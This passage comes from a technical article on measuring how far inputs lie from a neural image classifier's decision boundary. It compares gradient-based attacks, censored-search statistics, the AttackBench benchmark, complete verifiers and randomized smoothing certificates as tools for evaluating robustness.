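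They mostly combine RR-BS with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which changes every pixel value by the full radius in a single step, in whichever direction initially increases the loss. This direction is the same at every radius, so RR-BS with FGSM is a line search along one ray, using one backward pass and 25 forward passes. With PGD, the direction can change from one radius to the next.

Their second algorithm, RR-Fast, replaces the bisection with an extrapolation. It measures the scores at the input and at L∞ distance 0.01 along the FGSM ray, and assumes that each score keeps changing at the same rate. If the original label has score h and slope h′, and a rival has score k and slope k′, the scores meet at

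(h − k) / (k′ − h′).

RR-Fast returns the smallest positive value over all rival classes. The paper prints the denominator with the opposite sign, which would discard exactly the classes whose scores are gaining on the predicted class's score. RR-Fast never tests the resulting point, so its estimate is not a guaranteed upper bound on the distance. Its step of 0.01 is about 11 times the median distance of 0.0009 that Yan and Weng report for correctly classified images on a network with standard training. For such images, the measured slope would mostly reflect the network's behavior beyond the boundary.

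On CIFAR-10, RR-Fast processed 825 images per second, compared with 60 for RR-BS with FGSM and 18 for FAB. For all three, a wrong prediction had about a 96% chance of receiving a shorter distance than a correct one. Detecting errors therefore does not seem to require very accurate distances. Yan and Weng did not test how close their distances were to the true ones.

### How a failed attack misleads the bisection

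A ball of radius 0.04 contains the ball of radius 0.03 around the same input, so a perfect attack that succeeds at 0.03 must also succeed at 0.04. Bisection over the radius relies on this, but an imperfect attack can succeed at the smaller radius and fail at the larger one.

Suppose an attack finds a flip at radii between 0.025 and 0.035, fails between 0.035 and 0.06, and succeeds again from 0.06 up. RR-BS starting at 0.01 fails at 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04 and succeeds at 0.08. It then bisects between 0.04 and 0.08 and returns about 0.06. It ruled out all radii below 0.04 because the attack failed there, although the attack would have found a flip at 0.025.

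FGSM can succeed at one radius and fail at a larger one when the ray enters another label's region and leaves it again. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM could not change the label of every image even at very large radii, so the doubling stage also needs a cap. With PGD, the step length often grows with the radius. Croce and Hein, for example, used steps of a tenth of the radius in L∞. A larger radius can then lead the search along a different path, where it misses a label change that smaller steps would have found.

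Testing more radii makes this error less likely. Once a search has found a flip, it can also start from that point at larger radii, where the same perturbation is still permitted. The search should record the norm of each flipping perturbation, which can be smaller than the permitted radius, and return the smallest norm.

### When gradients are uninformative

Gradients can be almost zero even when the boundary is close. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the correct label. With two labels and a score gap m, this gradient equals the gradient of the gap times a factor of size 1/(1 + eᵐ). For the linear classifier from the first section, the gap at (1, 1) is 5 and the factor is 0.0067. Multiplying the scores by 100 raises the gap to 500 and reduces the factor to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds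 to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, although the boundary is still at distance 1.

The first-order estimate does not have this problem, because the gap and its gradient both grow by a factor of 100. Croce and Hein demonstrated the difference on a CIFAR-10 network from a published defence, at L∞ distance 8/255:

| Search | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD | 90.2% |
| PGD after dividing all scores by a million | 12.9% |
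| The same with larger steps | 2.5% |
| FAB | 0.3% |

Dividing the scores by a million does not change any label, so almost all the robustness first measured with PGD came from the scale of the scores.

The first-order estimate is also wrong for some other networks. Suppose a classifier rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before computing its scores. Small changes to the input usually have no effect on the scores, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the estimated distance is infinite. Rounding moves the boundary only slightly, and a label-only search can still find it. Random steps inside a model can also make the gradient unreliable, because a direction that helps in one pass may not help in the next.

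A gradient can also be accurate but come from an unhelpful loss. In 2020, Chen and Gu tested RayS on five CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist perturbations. They also ran PGD on these networks, once with the cross-entropy loss and once with the score gap. The table shows robust accuracy at an L∞ distance of 0.031, with 100 steps for PGD.

| Training method | PGD | PGD on the score gap | RayS |
|---|---|---|---|
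| Adversarial training | 50.6% | 51.5% | 54.0% |
| TRADES | 56.3% | 55.3% | 57.3% |
| Sensible adversarial training | 60.1% | 57.9% | 42.5% |
| Feature scattering | 70.4% | 54.8% | 44.5% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 75.3% | 68.9% | 46.9% |

The network trained with adversarial interpolation had 28 points lower robust accuracy under RayS than under PGD. It looked the most robust of the five networks under PGD but came third under RayS, behind TRADES and ordinary adversarial training.

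Chen and Gu attribute the difference to the loss functions. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the correct label's probability, so it can be the same at two inputs even though another label is much closer to overtaking the correct one at one of them. The results for feature scattering fit this explanation, since switching to the score gap removed 16 of the 26 percentage points between PGD and RayS. A result for adversarial interpolation also fits. SignHunter, a search that uses the cross-entropy loss but not the model's gradients, left a robust accuracy of 73.6%, almost as high as PGD's, so a lack of usable gradients cannot be the whole explanation.

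RayS did slightly worse than PGD on the first two networks, so it overestimated the distance to the boundary for some images. The true robust accuracy of the other three networks may therefore be lower than the RayS estimate.

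## What a limited search leaves out

Every distance search has a cap on distance and a query budget. Inputs whose nearest boundary lies beyond the cap get no recorded distance. The budget ends the search before it has found the shortest perturbation, so the recorded distances are too large.

Suppose an input's true distance to the nearest decision boundary is 0.4. If the search is capped at a distance of 0.3, it won't find a label change, however many queries it uses. If the cap is 3.0 but the search uses few queries, it might return 0.9. Raising the cap solves the first problem, and using more queries solves the second.

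### Extra queries can only lower the result

A flip at distance 0.9 remains an upper bound on the distance to the nearest boundary, whatever the search does next. If the search keeps its shortest flip, each further query either finds a shorter one or leaves the result unchanged. As Scionis and colleagues point out, more queries can therefore show that a model is weaker than it looked, but never that it is stronger.

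Some programs return the last point they reach instead of the shortest flip they found. If a search finds flips at 0.62, 0.55 and 0.70, in that order, such a program will report 0.70, and stopping it earlier would have given a better answer. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attack programs, describes returning the last point as typical of many existing implementations.

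The rule also applies only when the extra queries continue the same search. Many attacks shrink their steps on a schedule that depends on the planned length of the run, so a 2,000-step run follows a different path from a 1,000-step run and may end at a longer distance. An evaluator who has done both runs should keep the shorter distance for each input.

### What a censored search proves

A censored search with a cap of 1.2 shows only that the points it tested kept their label. It doesn't establish a lower bound on the distance, so recording the result as "greater than 1.2" would overstate it. A search that runs out of queries before reaching its cap shows even less, because part of the range is untested.

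### Averages when some distances are missing

Suppose ten inputs have true distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.5 and 4.0. To isolate the effect of the cap, suppose the search finds the exact distance whenever that distance is within the cap. With a cap of 1.2, six searches find a flip and the other four are censored.

The true mean is 1.35. The mean of the six flips is 0.63, because leaving out the censored inputs removes the largest distances. Substituting the cap for each missing distance gives 0.86, which is still too low. The median is the average of the fifth and sixth smallest distances, 0.9 and 1.1, so it stays at 1.0 whatever the four missing distances are. Other caps give these results:

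| Cap | Flips | Mean of the flips | Mean with the cap substituted | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 3 | 0.37 | 0.53 | unknown |
| 1.2 | 6 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 8 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 1.0 |
| 5.0 | 10 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.0 |

The mean flip distance can even fall when a model becomes more robust. If further training moved the flips at 0.9 and 1.1 out to 1.3, the search would miss them because they lie beyond its cap of 1.2, and the mean of the four remaining flips would be 0.45.

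The median cannot be determined once half or more of the searches are censored. It also depends on the searches finding the flips that lie within the cap. If one search missed the flip at 0.5, five of the ten searches would be censored and the median would be unknown, although only four distances exceed the cap.

A small query budget makes this more likely. If it made every distance 20% too large, the shortest flip for the input at 1.1 would be at 1.32, beyond the cap, and again only five flips would remain. The mean with the cap substituted would rise from 0.86 to 0.92, which is closer to the true mean of 1.35 only because the two errors partly cancel.

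### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

Medical researchers face a similar problem when a study ends before every patient has relapsed or died. Their standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I*. Applied to distances, it estimates S(r), the share of inputs that have not flipped by distance r. S starts at 1, and at each distance rⱼ where flips occur it changes to

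S(rⱼ) = S(rⱼ₋₁) · (1 − dⱼ/nⱼ),

where dⱼ is the number of flips at rⱼ and nⱼ is the number of inputs still under search just before it. An input whose search stopped at 0.6 counts in every nⱼ up to 0.6 and then drops out.

If all searches have the same cap, the formula for S(r) only gives the share of inputs without a flip by distance r, and it gives no estimate beyond the cap. The method is useful when searches stop at different distances. Suppose a computer failure stopped the searches for the inputs at 0.9, 1.4 and 2.5 when they had reached 0.6, while the other seven continued to 1.2.

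| Flip at | Inputs still under search | Estimated share left | True share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 1.1 | 3 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

The estimate at 1.1 is 0.35, and the true value is 0.40. Treating the three interrupted inputs as unflipped would give 0.50, and leaving them out would give 0.29.

The method assumes that the inputs whose searches stopped early would have gone on to flip at the same rate as the others. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* warns that the estimate can be biased if this is false. Suppose the searches that stopped at 0.6 were instead those for the three most distant inputs, at 1.8, 2.5 and 4.0, because the network's gradients vanished there. The estimate at 1.1 would then be 0.18, less than half the true value. The assumption can also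 fail in other fields. *General Internet service assessment by latency including partial measurements* applies the method to network delays and finds that the hidden delays are not independent of the observed ones. It therefore assumes instead that a missing value carries no information about the true delay.

A more basic problem is that a weak search can stop at 1.2 without finding a flip even when the distance is less than 1.2. *Too much information* uses the Kaplan–Meier estimate for the running times of programs that solve logical formulas, where this problem does not arise. If a program is stopped after an hour without an answer, its solving time is certainly more than an hour.

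The recorded flips do not fit the method either. Clark and colleagues describe patients who are first examined three months after surgery. If a patient's cancer has already returned by then, it returned at an unknown earlier time, and that time is "left censored". A flip at 0.9 is also left censored, because the true distance may be anything up to 0.9, but the Kaplan–Meier formula treats it as exactly 0.9. The estimate therefore describes the distances this search would record if it could always continue to the largest cap, including all the overestimates.

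### The mean up to the cap

Replacing distances above the cap with the cap itself gives a mean that underestimates the overall mean, but it is a valid summary if it is labelled correctly. For a distance D and a cap c, it is the mean of min(D, c), which equals the area under S(r) from 0 to c. In the example, the mean distance up to 1.2 is 0.86. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend the equivalent quantity for clinical trials.

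With a common cap, the only assumption this mean requires about the inputs that did not flip is that their true distances exceed the cap. If the search missed the flip at 0.5 and counted that input as 1.2, the mean would rise from 0.86 to 0.93.

The mean distance can only be interpreted alongside its cap. Raising the cap from 1.2 to 2.0 raises the mean from 0.86 to 1.10, so the same model would look 28% more robust. Comparisons between models therefore need a shared cap. If the caps differ, an evaluator can recompute both means using the smaller one. *Comparative effectiveness research with average hazard for censored time-to-event outcomes* advises choosing the analogous time limit before the study, at a point that enough patients will reach.

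Even when two models share a cap, its value can change which one is ahead. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* notes that the difference between two restricted means can change sign if the curves cross. For example, a second model whose ten inputs all lie at distance 1.0 has a mean of 1.0 with a cap of either 1.2 or 2.0, but it is ahead of the first model with the lower cap and behind it with the higher one.

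### AttackBench

AttackBench measures how much the choice of search matters when every search has the same query budget. Cinà, Rony and colleagues tested 102 implementations of about 20 gradient-guided attacks, taken from six software libraries and the attacks' original code. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 networks and 35 on four ImageNet networks. That makes 650 experiments, although the paper gives the total as 815.

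The benchmark wraps each network in a program that counts forward and backward passes separately for every image. The limit is 2,000 queries, enough for 1,000 steps with one pass of each kind. After that, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can finish running but cannot improve. The wrapper also records the shortest perturbation found at any point that changes the label, even if the attack returns a longer one.

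For attacks that work at a fixed radius, AttackBench searches over the radius by bisection, much as RR-BS does. It tries ten radii and divides the 2,000 queries among them.

#### The optimality score

For each image, AttackBench takes the shortest flip found by any attack and uses these distances to draw a best-known robustness curve. Let ε₀ be the distance at which this curve reaches zero, A the accuracy on unperturbed images, U the area under the tested attack's curve up to ε₀, and U\* the area under the best-known curve. The attack's score is

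(Aε₀ − U) / (Aε₀ − U\*).

(The paper prints the height of the curve at ε₀ in place of A, but its explanation makes clear that this should be the accuracy on unperturbed images.) A score of 1 means the attack matched the best-known distance for every image, and a score of 0 means it found no flip closer than ε₀. The overall score is the average over the networks.

In the ten-input example, suppose the model classifies every input correctly and the best-known distances are the true ones. Then A = 1, ε₀ = 4.0 and U\* = 1.35. An attack whose distances are all 20% too long has U = 1.54, so it scores 2.46/2.65, or 93%. An attack whose distances are all twice the true ones still scores 68%. The single input at 4.0 raises these scores by stretching the range. Without it, the attack with the 20% error would score 89%. An attack can therefore score above 90% with errors that are too large when the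 distances themselves matter.

The score is also relative to the attacks in the pool. If they all miss a nearby part of the boundary, the best of them can still score close to 100%.

#### Which attacks scored well

On CIFAR-10, the best L2 attack was DDN, with an average score of 92.9%, and the best L∞ attack was a version of APGD (PGD with an adaptive step size), with 97.6%. No attack reached 100% in any norm, so combining several attacks gives shorter distances than any one alone.

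Averages can hide failures on particular networks. These are L2 scores for three of the CIFAR-10 networks:

| Attack and source of the code | Standard training | Adversarial training with generated data | Defence that makes gradients unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, Foolbox library | 98.0% | 96.6% | 83.2% |
| APGD, AdvLib library | 96.8% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| FAB, original code | 96.8% | 93.6% | 1.4% |
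| DeepFool, Foolbox library | 67.2% | 50.0% | 0.9% |

On the third network, DeepFool changed the label of every image but scored only 0.9% because almost all the distances it found were far too long. A 100% success rate at unlimited distance therefore shows only that a search can find some label change for each image.

Cinà, Rony and colleagues ran the attacks with their default settings. These settings matter a lot for some attacks, as FAB's results on the MNIST network showed.

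Some entries in the detailed tables also look wrong. One version of APGD has a score of 66.2% on the network with standard training, although it made only one forward pass per image and no backward passes. It succeeded on 5.2% of images, presumably ones that the network misclassified from the start. The formula should give such an attack a score of 0.

### When versions of one attack disagree

Different implementations of the same attack can give very different distances. For L1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code scored 90.9%, while the version in the ART library scored about 26%. The ART version makes five random starts at each radius instead of one, so it used up its queries before trying smaller radii.

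The loss function can matter just as much. For APGD on ImageNet, the original code reached 36.2% in L2 and 39.1% in L∞, while the AdvLib version reached 95.9% and 97%. The original code used the cross-entropy loss, while AdvLib used a ratio of two gaps between the model's scores, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant.

Other differences affect only the number of queries. Some versions of FAB use two backward passes to compute the gradients of two scores separately, when one pass through their difference would be enough. Cinà, Rony and colleagues also found programs that crash, including one that stops if its starting points do not flip every image.

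A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), describes three recurring flaws in robustness tests: researchers test attacks on different models with different measures, developers rewrite attacks for libraries without checking them against the original code, and some attacks get more computation than others. Any of these can make a vulnerable model appear robust. The paper recommends auditing an attack's code before relying on it, especially for safety-critical uses.

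The follow-up credits the 90.9% score for APGD to AdvLib, but the first paper credits it to the original code. The first paper appears to be right, because its results for individual networks average about 91% for the original code and 81% for AdvLib's APGD.

### Plotting the best distance against queries

The simplest way to check a query budget is to record the shortest flip found so far after every few queries and plot it against the number of queries used. Scionis and colleagues record it every ten queries. If the curve is still falling at the end, the budget is too small. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends doubling the number of iterations and checking that the attack does not improve.

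The evaluator should look at individual inputs as well as the median, because the median can be steady while the distances for some inputs are still falling. A useful measure is the share of inputs whose shortest distance found fell by more than, say, 1% during the second half of the search budget.

The number of iterations or queries needed depends on the search method, the network and the norm. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, gradient-guided attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at an L∞ distance of 8/255 should converge within 100 to 1,000 iterations. The paper says it is not unusual for attacks without access to gradients to need over 100,000 queries, and it mentions cases where even gradient-guided attacks needed a million iterations.

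Scionis and colleagues tested combinations of attacks with total budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. On one CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy at an L1 distance of 12 fell from 7.0% to 4.9% and then to 4.4%. At an L∞ distance of 8/255, it fell only from 57.5% to 57.4%. So 4,000 queries were enough for the L∞ result to level off, but not for the L1 result.

### Adding restarts

A curve that levels off may only show that the search is stuck. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) gives an example from a published defence for CIFAR-10, tested at an L∞ distance of 0.01. The defence had a reported accuracy of 48%, which fell as follows:

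| Change to the attack | Remaining accuracy |
|---|---|
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 iterations | 20% |
| 250 iterations | 10% |
| More than 250 iterations | 10% |
| Three runs of 250 iterations | 7% |
| A different attack, 20 steps | 5% |

After 250 iterations the attack appeared to have converged, but half of the remaining accuracy was still false. The last attack in the table approached the boundary from the other side, starting from strongly perturbed images that already had a different label and moving along the boundary towards the original image.

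Longer runs and extra starting points can thus have very different effects. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), an attack with 100 steps and no restarts lowered a network's accuracy only from 57.4% to 57.2%. With 1,000 restarts, accuracy fell to 52.9%. The 52.9% figure comes from a subset of 1,000 images, but the sampling error of about 1.6 points is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

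The budgets chosen by Scionis and colleagues also favor restarts over longer runs. Their procedure repeatedly gives queries to whichever attack improves the score most per query, with at most 1,000 for any single run. Of the 12,000 queries in the largest L∞ budget, 8,700 went to restarts. Both APGD runs received only 700 queries for their first start, although the limit was 1,000.

A search with a few restarts can still miss the smallest change to the input that flips the label. If each start has a 5% chance of leading to it, 20 independent starts will all miss it 36% of the time, and 60 will all miss it 5% of the time.

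The starting points also have to be at a suitable distance from the input. For FAB, Croce and Hein draw each one at random from a sphere around the input whose radius is half the best distance so far, so later starts move closer as the search finds shorter flips. With 100 iterations, each start takes 303 queries, including three for the final line search, so 100 starts take about 30,000.

Restarts should add to the budget of the first run. In the ART version of APGD, they divided it.

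### Raising the cap

When many searches end without a flip, a higher cap can show whether the inputs are far from the boundary. Suppose a search with a cap of 1.2 finds nothing, and a second search with a cap of 2.4 finds a flip at 1.9. That flip gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary. It also lies across the boundary, so another search can start there and move towards the input. If that search ends 0.8 from the input, the first search missed a flip within its cap.

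The number of points in a sweep has to grow with the cap to keep the step the same. With 30 points, the step is 0.04 at a cap of 1.2 but 0.08 at a cap of 2.4, so the wider sweep can skip narrow intervals that the shorter one would have found. Keeping the results of the old search avoids losing any flips that search found.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends extending the range until the attack succeeds on every input. For images in L∞, nearly all searches should succeed at a distance of 0.5, because a perturbation of that size can turn any image with pixel values between 0 and 1 into the same uniform grey. Every image whose label differs from the grey image's label therefore has a true distance of at most 0.5. The ten labels are equally common in the CIFAR-10 test set, so true robust accuracy at that distance cannot exceed 10%. If accuracy under an attack is still 30%, the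 attack missed a flip for at least 20% of the images.

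## Checking estimates against exact and certified distances

A search returns an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. An evaluator also needs a certified lower bound to judge how far that upper bound is from the true distance. If a search finds a label change at L∞ distance 0.060 and a proof rules out any within 0.020, the true distance lies between the two, so the search's result is at most three times the true distance.

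### Closing the bracket

A complete verifier is a program that, given enough time, settles whether any perturbation within a chosen radius changes the label. It returns either a proof that none does or a perturbation that does. Bisecting over the radius then narrows the bracket:

| Radius tested | Verifier's answer | Bracket afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | none yet | 0.020 to 0.060 |
| 0.040 | flip, at distance 0.036 | 0.020 to 0.036 |
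| 0.028 | proof of no flip | 0.028 to 0.036 |
| 0.032 | timeout | 0.028 to 0.036 |
| 0.030 | proof of no flip | 0.030 to 0.036 |
| 0.034 | flip, at distance 0.034 | 0.030 to 0.034 |

The search's result of 0.060 was therefore between 76% and 100% too large. The timeout at 0.032 moves neither end of the bracket because, like a censored search, it doesn't show whether the boundary lies within that radius. Counting it as a proof could produce a false lower bound. The verifier can still test radii on either side, but the bracket will continue to include 0.032 until the verifier has more time.

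Unlike bisection over a fixed-radius attack, this procedure cannot discard the wrong interval, because a proof covers the whole ball.

### How a verifier covers a whole ball

Each ReLU unit either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once every unit's state is fixed, the scores are linear and the problem is easy. The difficulty is the number of combinations of states, which can double with each undetermined unit.

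Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give these choices to a general-purpose solver. Suppose a unit's input x can range from l < 0 to u > 0 inside the ball. Its output y then satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l(1 − a),

where a is either 0 or 1. Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and a = 1 forces y to equal x. The solver looks for the smallest perturbation that satisfies these constraints for every unit and changes the label.

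Relaxed methods let a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much faster to solve but allows outputs that the network cannot produce. With l = −1, u = 3 and x = 0, the real output is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow any value from 0 to 0.75. These errors build up across layers, so the resulting lower bounds on the distance are valid but can be far below the true distance.

Most current verifiers combine the two approaches using branch and bound. They first try a relaxation. If it neither proves the ball safe nor yields a real flip, they split the problem into two cases, according to whether a chosen unit's input is positive or negative, and try again on each. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which two rounds of splitting produce four cases. The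 relaxation proves two of them safe, raises a false alarm in the third and finds a real violation in the fourth.

Their own method checks the cases most likely to contain a violation first, and was up to 80 times faster than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 problems. It helps most when a violation exists, because proving that there is none requires covering every case, whatever the order. In a bisection, it should therefore do more to lower the upper end of the bracket than to raise the lower end.

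### Attacks compared with exact distances

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017), an early comparison, used a verifier called Reluplex to check the weighted-sum attack from the section on gradients. For each of ten MNIST digits, they looked for the shortest perturbation that would change the network's label to each of the nine others, which makes 90 searches per network and norm. The networks had fewer than 100 hidden units. Each search was a bisection that started from the attack's result and stopped when the bracket was narrower than 0.001.

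| Training and norm | Searches completed | Attack's average distance | Minimal average distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, L∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 |
| Adversarial, L∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 |
| Adversarial, L1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 |

Only six searches finished for the standard network in L1, too few to be useful. In the other cases, the minimal perturbation was on average 11.6% shorter than the attack's in L∞ and 6.2% shorter in L1. The attack's perturbations were therefore about 13% and 6.6% longer than the minimum, which is probably the basis for the paper's conclusion that the attack was often within 6.6% to 13% of the optimum.

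The averages exclude searches that timed out, which tended to have longer distances. For the standard network in L∞, the attack's average distance was 0.042 over the completed searches but 0.063 over all 90.

Some errors were much larger than the average. In many cases the minimal perturbation was 30% or 40% shorter than the attack's, even on these tiny networks. For one image of a 9, the gap ranged from 21% to 47% depending on the target label. Carlini and colleagues traced the worst cases to gradient steps that initially led away from the minimal perturbation. The attack converged to it when they started with a small step in its direction, but random starting steps helped little, so restarts do not reliably fix this kind of error.

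The attack measured the benefit of adversarial training well. On the 35 searches that finished for both networks, the average distance it found rose from 0.042 to 0.18, a factor of 4.3, while the average minimal distance rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. For seven of the 35, however, adversarial training shortened the minimal distance.

The mixed-integer verifier was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, which allowed Tjeng and colleagues to check PGD on the full MNIST test set. They used four networks of the same design, each trained to resist perturbations up to a different L∞ radius, and tested each at its own radius:

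| Radius | Robust accuracy under PGD | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 95.6% |
| 0.2 | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| 0.3 | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 0.4 | 60.8% | 51.0% |

PGD nearly always succeeded when an image's true distance was small. It failed much more often when the distance was just under the permitted radius, probably because only a small part of the ball then leads to a flip. These runs used a single random start, so more starts might have narrowed the gap. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could be trained to look robust under PGD without being so, by having most of its flips lie just inside the test radius.

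### Brackets from relaxed bounds

When exact verification is too slow, an evaluator can compare the upper bound on the distance from an attack with a lower bound from a convex relaxation. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) measured the gap between these bounds in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*. They solved the tightest relaxation that treats each layer separately, and their experiments took over 22 years of processor time in total.

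For MNIST networks with standard or adversarial training, the distance found by PGD was 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bound. On CIFAR-10 the factor was 1.5 to 2. It fell below 1.5 only for MNIST networks trained with the relaxation itself. Each figure comes from ten images. The tightest relaxation was only slightly better than a much faster approximate one, so more computing power would not close the gap without a different kind of relaxation.

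A factor of 5 between the lower bound and PGD's upper bound can come from error in either one, so PGD's result is not necessarily five times too large. On small networks, most of the gap comes from the lower bound. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact L∞ distances for MNIST networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 units and found that the best relaxed bound was less than half the true distance.

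Robust accuracy shows the same pattern. For an adversarially trained MNIST network with two layers of 100 units, PGD gave an estimate of 84.1% at radius 0.1, while the tightest relaxation certified only 38.4%. A mixed-integer solver given an hour per image bounded the true value between 65.6% and 83.8%, so PGD may have overstated robust accuracy by as much as 18.5 points.

### Robustness distributions

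In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues used a verifier to measure a distance for every image instead of checking one radius. They define an image's critical perturbation size as the largest perturbation for which its label provably stays correct, and call the distribution of these sizes over many images a robustness distribution. This distribution contains the same information as a robustness curve for the correctly classified images.

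One study tested 12 MNIST networks with standard training, using 100 training and 100 test images and 200 L∞ radii from 0.001 to 0.399. The verifier narrowed the bracket to a single step of 0.002 in all but 61 of 2,301 cases.

Running two queries at once, at different radii, saved time because one result can settle both. If the verifier proves the larger radius safe, the smaller one is safe too, and if it finds a flip within the smaller radius, that flip also lies within the larger one. This reduced the average time per image from 9,781 to 6,717 seconds, which is still almost two hours.

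The curves of some networks crossed. At a radius of 0.012, one network kept the correct label for all the training images it had classified correctly, while another did so for 93% of its own. At 0.04, the first kept the correct label for 49% and the second for 66%.

For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test found no significant departure from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the sizes are normally distributed. If this pattern were reliable, an evaluator could predict the whole curve from a few images. But a test on about 100 images can miss moderate departures, and the test found significant departures for many of the adversarially trained networks.

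### Which networks are within reach

Bosman and colleagues also tried harder cases, again with up to an hour per query. They used α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the field's annual competition in 2021, 2022 and 2023, for every network in the table below except the fully connected one. The table covers test images. An "unanswered query" is one that ended in a timeout or other error and left the bracket wider than one step.

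| Network | Training | Images with an unanswered query in the bracket | Images with no answer at all | Average bracket width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, four fully connected layers | Standard | 19% | 0% | 0.003 |
| | Adversarial | 31% | 0% | 0.003 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Standard | 76% | 0% | 0.012 |
| | Adversarial | 98% | 0% | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10, residual | Standard | 12% | 19% | 0.004 |
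| | Adversarial | 3% | 60% | 0.027 |
| Traffic signs, ten-layer convolutional | Standard | 85% | 0% | 0.016 |
| | Adversarial | 100% | 0% | 0.048 |

Nearly exact distances are therefore practical to compute for fully connected MNIST networks with hidden layers of about 1,000 units. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, most images have no bracket, and the brackets for the rest have an average width close to the standard reference size of 8/255, or 0.031.

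Checking a single radius is possible on larger networks, although size is a poor guide to whether a verifier can handle a network. Tjeng and colleagues checked a radius of 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLU units and settled all but 0.31% of the test images. They could prove that most units never change state inside the ball, which left about 1,900 uncertain units per image. However, the network had been trained to make such proofs easy, and it classified only 27% of unperturbed images correctly.

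Complete verifiers still cannot handle networks with billions of weights. An evaluator can measure a search's error on a small network with known distances, but the error may be different on a large one.

### Bounds from the steepest slope

The slope bound that lets a line search move ahead safely also gives a cheaper lower bound on the distance, m/L, where m is the score gap at the input and L is the gap's maximum slope. If L holds only within distance r of the input, the lower bound is the smaller of r and m/L. (The error bound of Brau and colleagues could also give a lower bound, but only within a distance that is hard to determine.)

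The classifier with the parabolic boundary from the section on gradients has the gap 1 + (1 − x₁)² − x₂, which is 2 at the input (0, 0). Within L2 distance r of this input, the steepest slope is √(4(1 + r)² + 1), at the point (−r, 0). The gap cannot reach zero within r if r times this slope is less than 2. The product reaches 2 at r = 0.60, so 0.60 is a certified lower bound on the distance. The true distance is 1.30. The bound is loose because it uses the slope at (−0.60, 0), although the nearest boundary point lies in a very different direction.

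For a deep network, the steepest slope is hard to calculate. CLEVER (Weng et al., 2018) estimates it by drawing batches of random points near the input and recording the largest gradient norm in each batch. The largest sampled slope is usually below the true maximum, so using it as L would make the distance estimate too large. CLEVER therefore fits an extreme-value distribution, a standard model for the maxima of large samples, to the batch maxima and uses the distribution's upper limit as L.

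CLEVER estimates the maximum gradient norm without proving a bound on it, so it does not provide the formal guarantees that Bosman and colleagues attribute to it. Ian Goodfellow raised this problem in 2018 and showed that CLEVER can overstate the distance when a network's gradients are uninformative. For example, if the two-feature classifier with score 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 12 first rounds both features to the nearest 0.1, CLEVER's estimate of the distance from (1, 1) is infinite, as is the first-order estimate, but the label changes at distance 0.96.

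CLEVER's developers replied that an evaluator with access to the model can replace such a step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. In this example, ignoring the rounding gives a slope of 5 and an estimate of 5/5 = 1. This is close to the true distance but slightly larger, so it is not a lower bound. The evaluator must also know which part of the model hides the gradients.

### Why a smoothing radius belongs to another classifier

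Randomised smoothing can certify much larger networks, but it certifies a new classifier built from the original one. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and returns the label that the original classifier gives most often. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, state the standard certificate: if the most common label has probability p > 1/2 under noise of standard deviation σ, the smoothed classifier's label cannot change within L2 distance

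σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For a linear classifier with two labels, this is the exact distance to the boundary, because noise then keeps the label with probability Φ(D/σ).

The original classifier can have a boundary much closer to the input than the smoothed classifier's certified radius. Suppose the two-feature classifier, now without rounding, also returns label A inside a disc of radius 0.05 around (1.3, 1.3). The original classifier's nearest boundary is then 0.37 from the input (1, 1). With σ = 0.5, noise moves the input into the disc 0.35% of the time and beyond the main boundary 2.3% of the time. The smoothed classifier therefore has p = 0.974 and a certified radius of 0.97.

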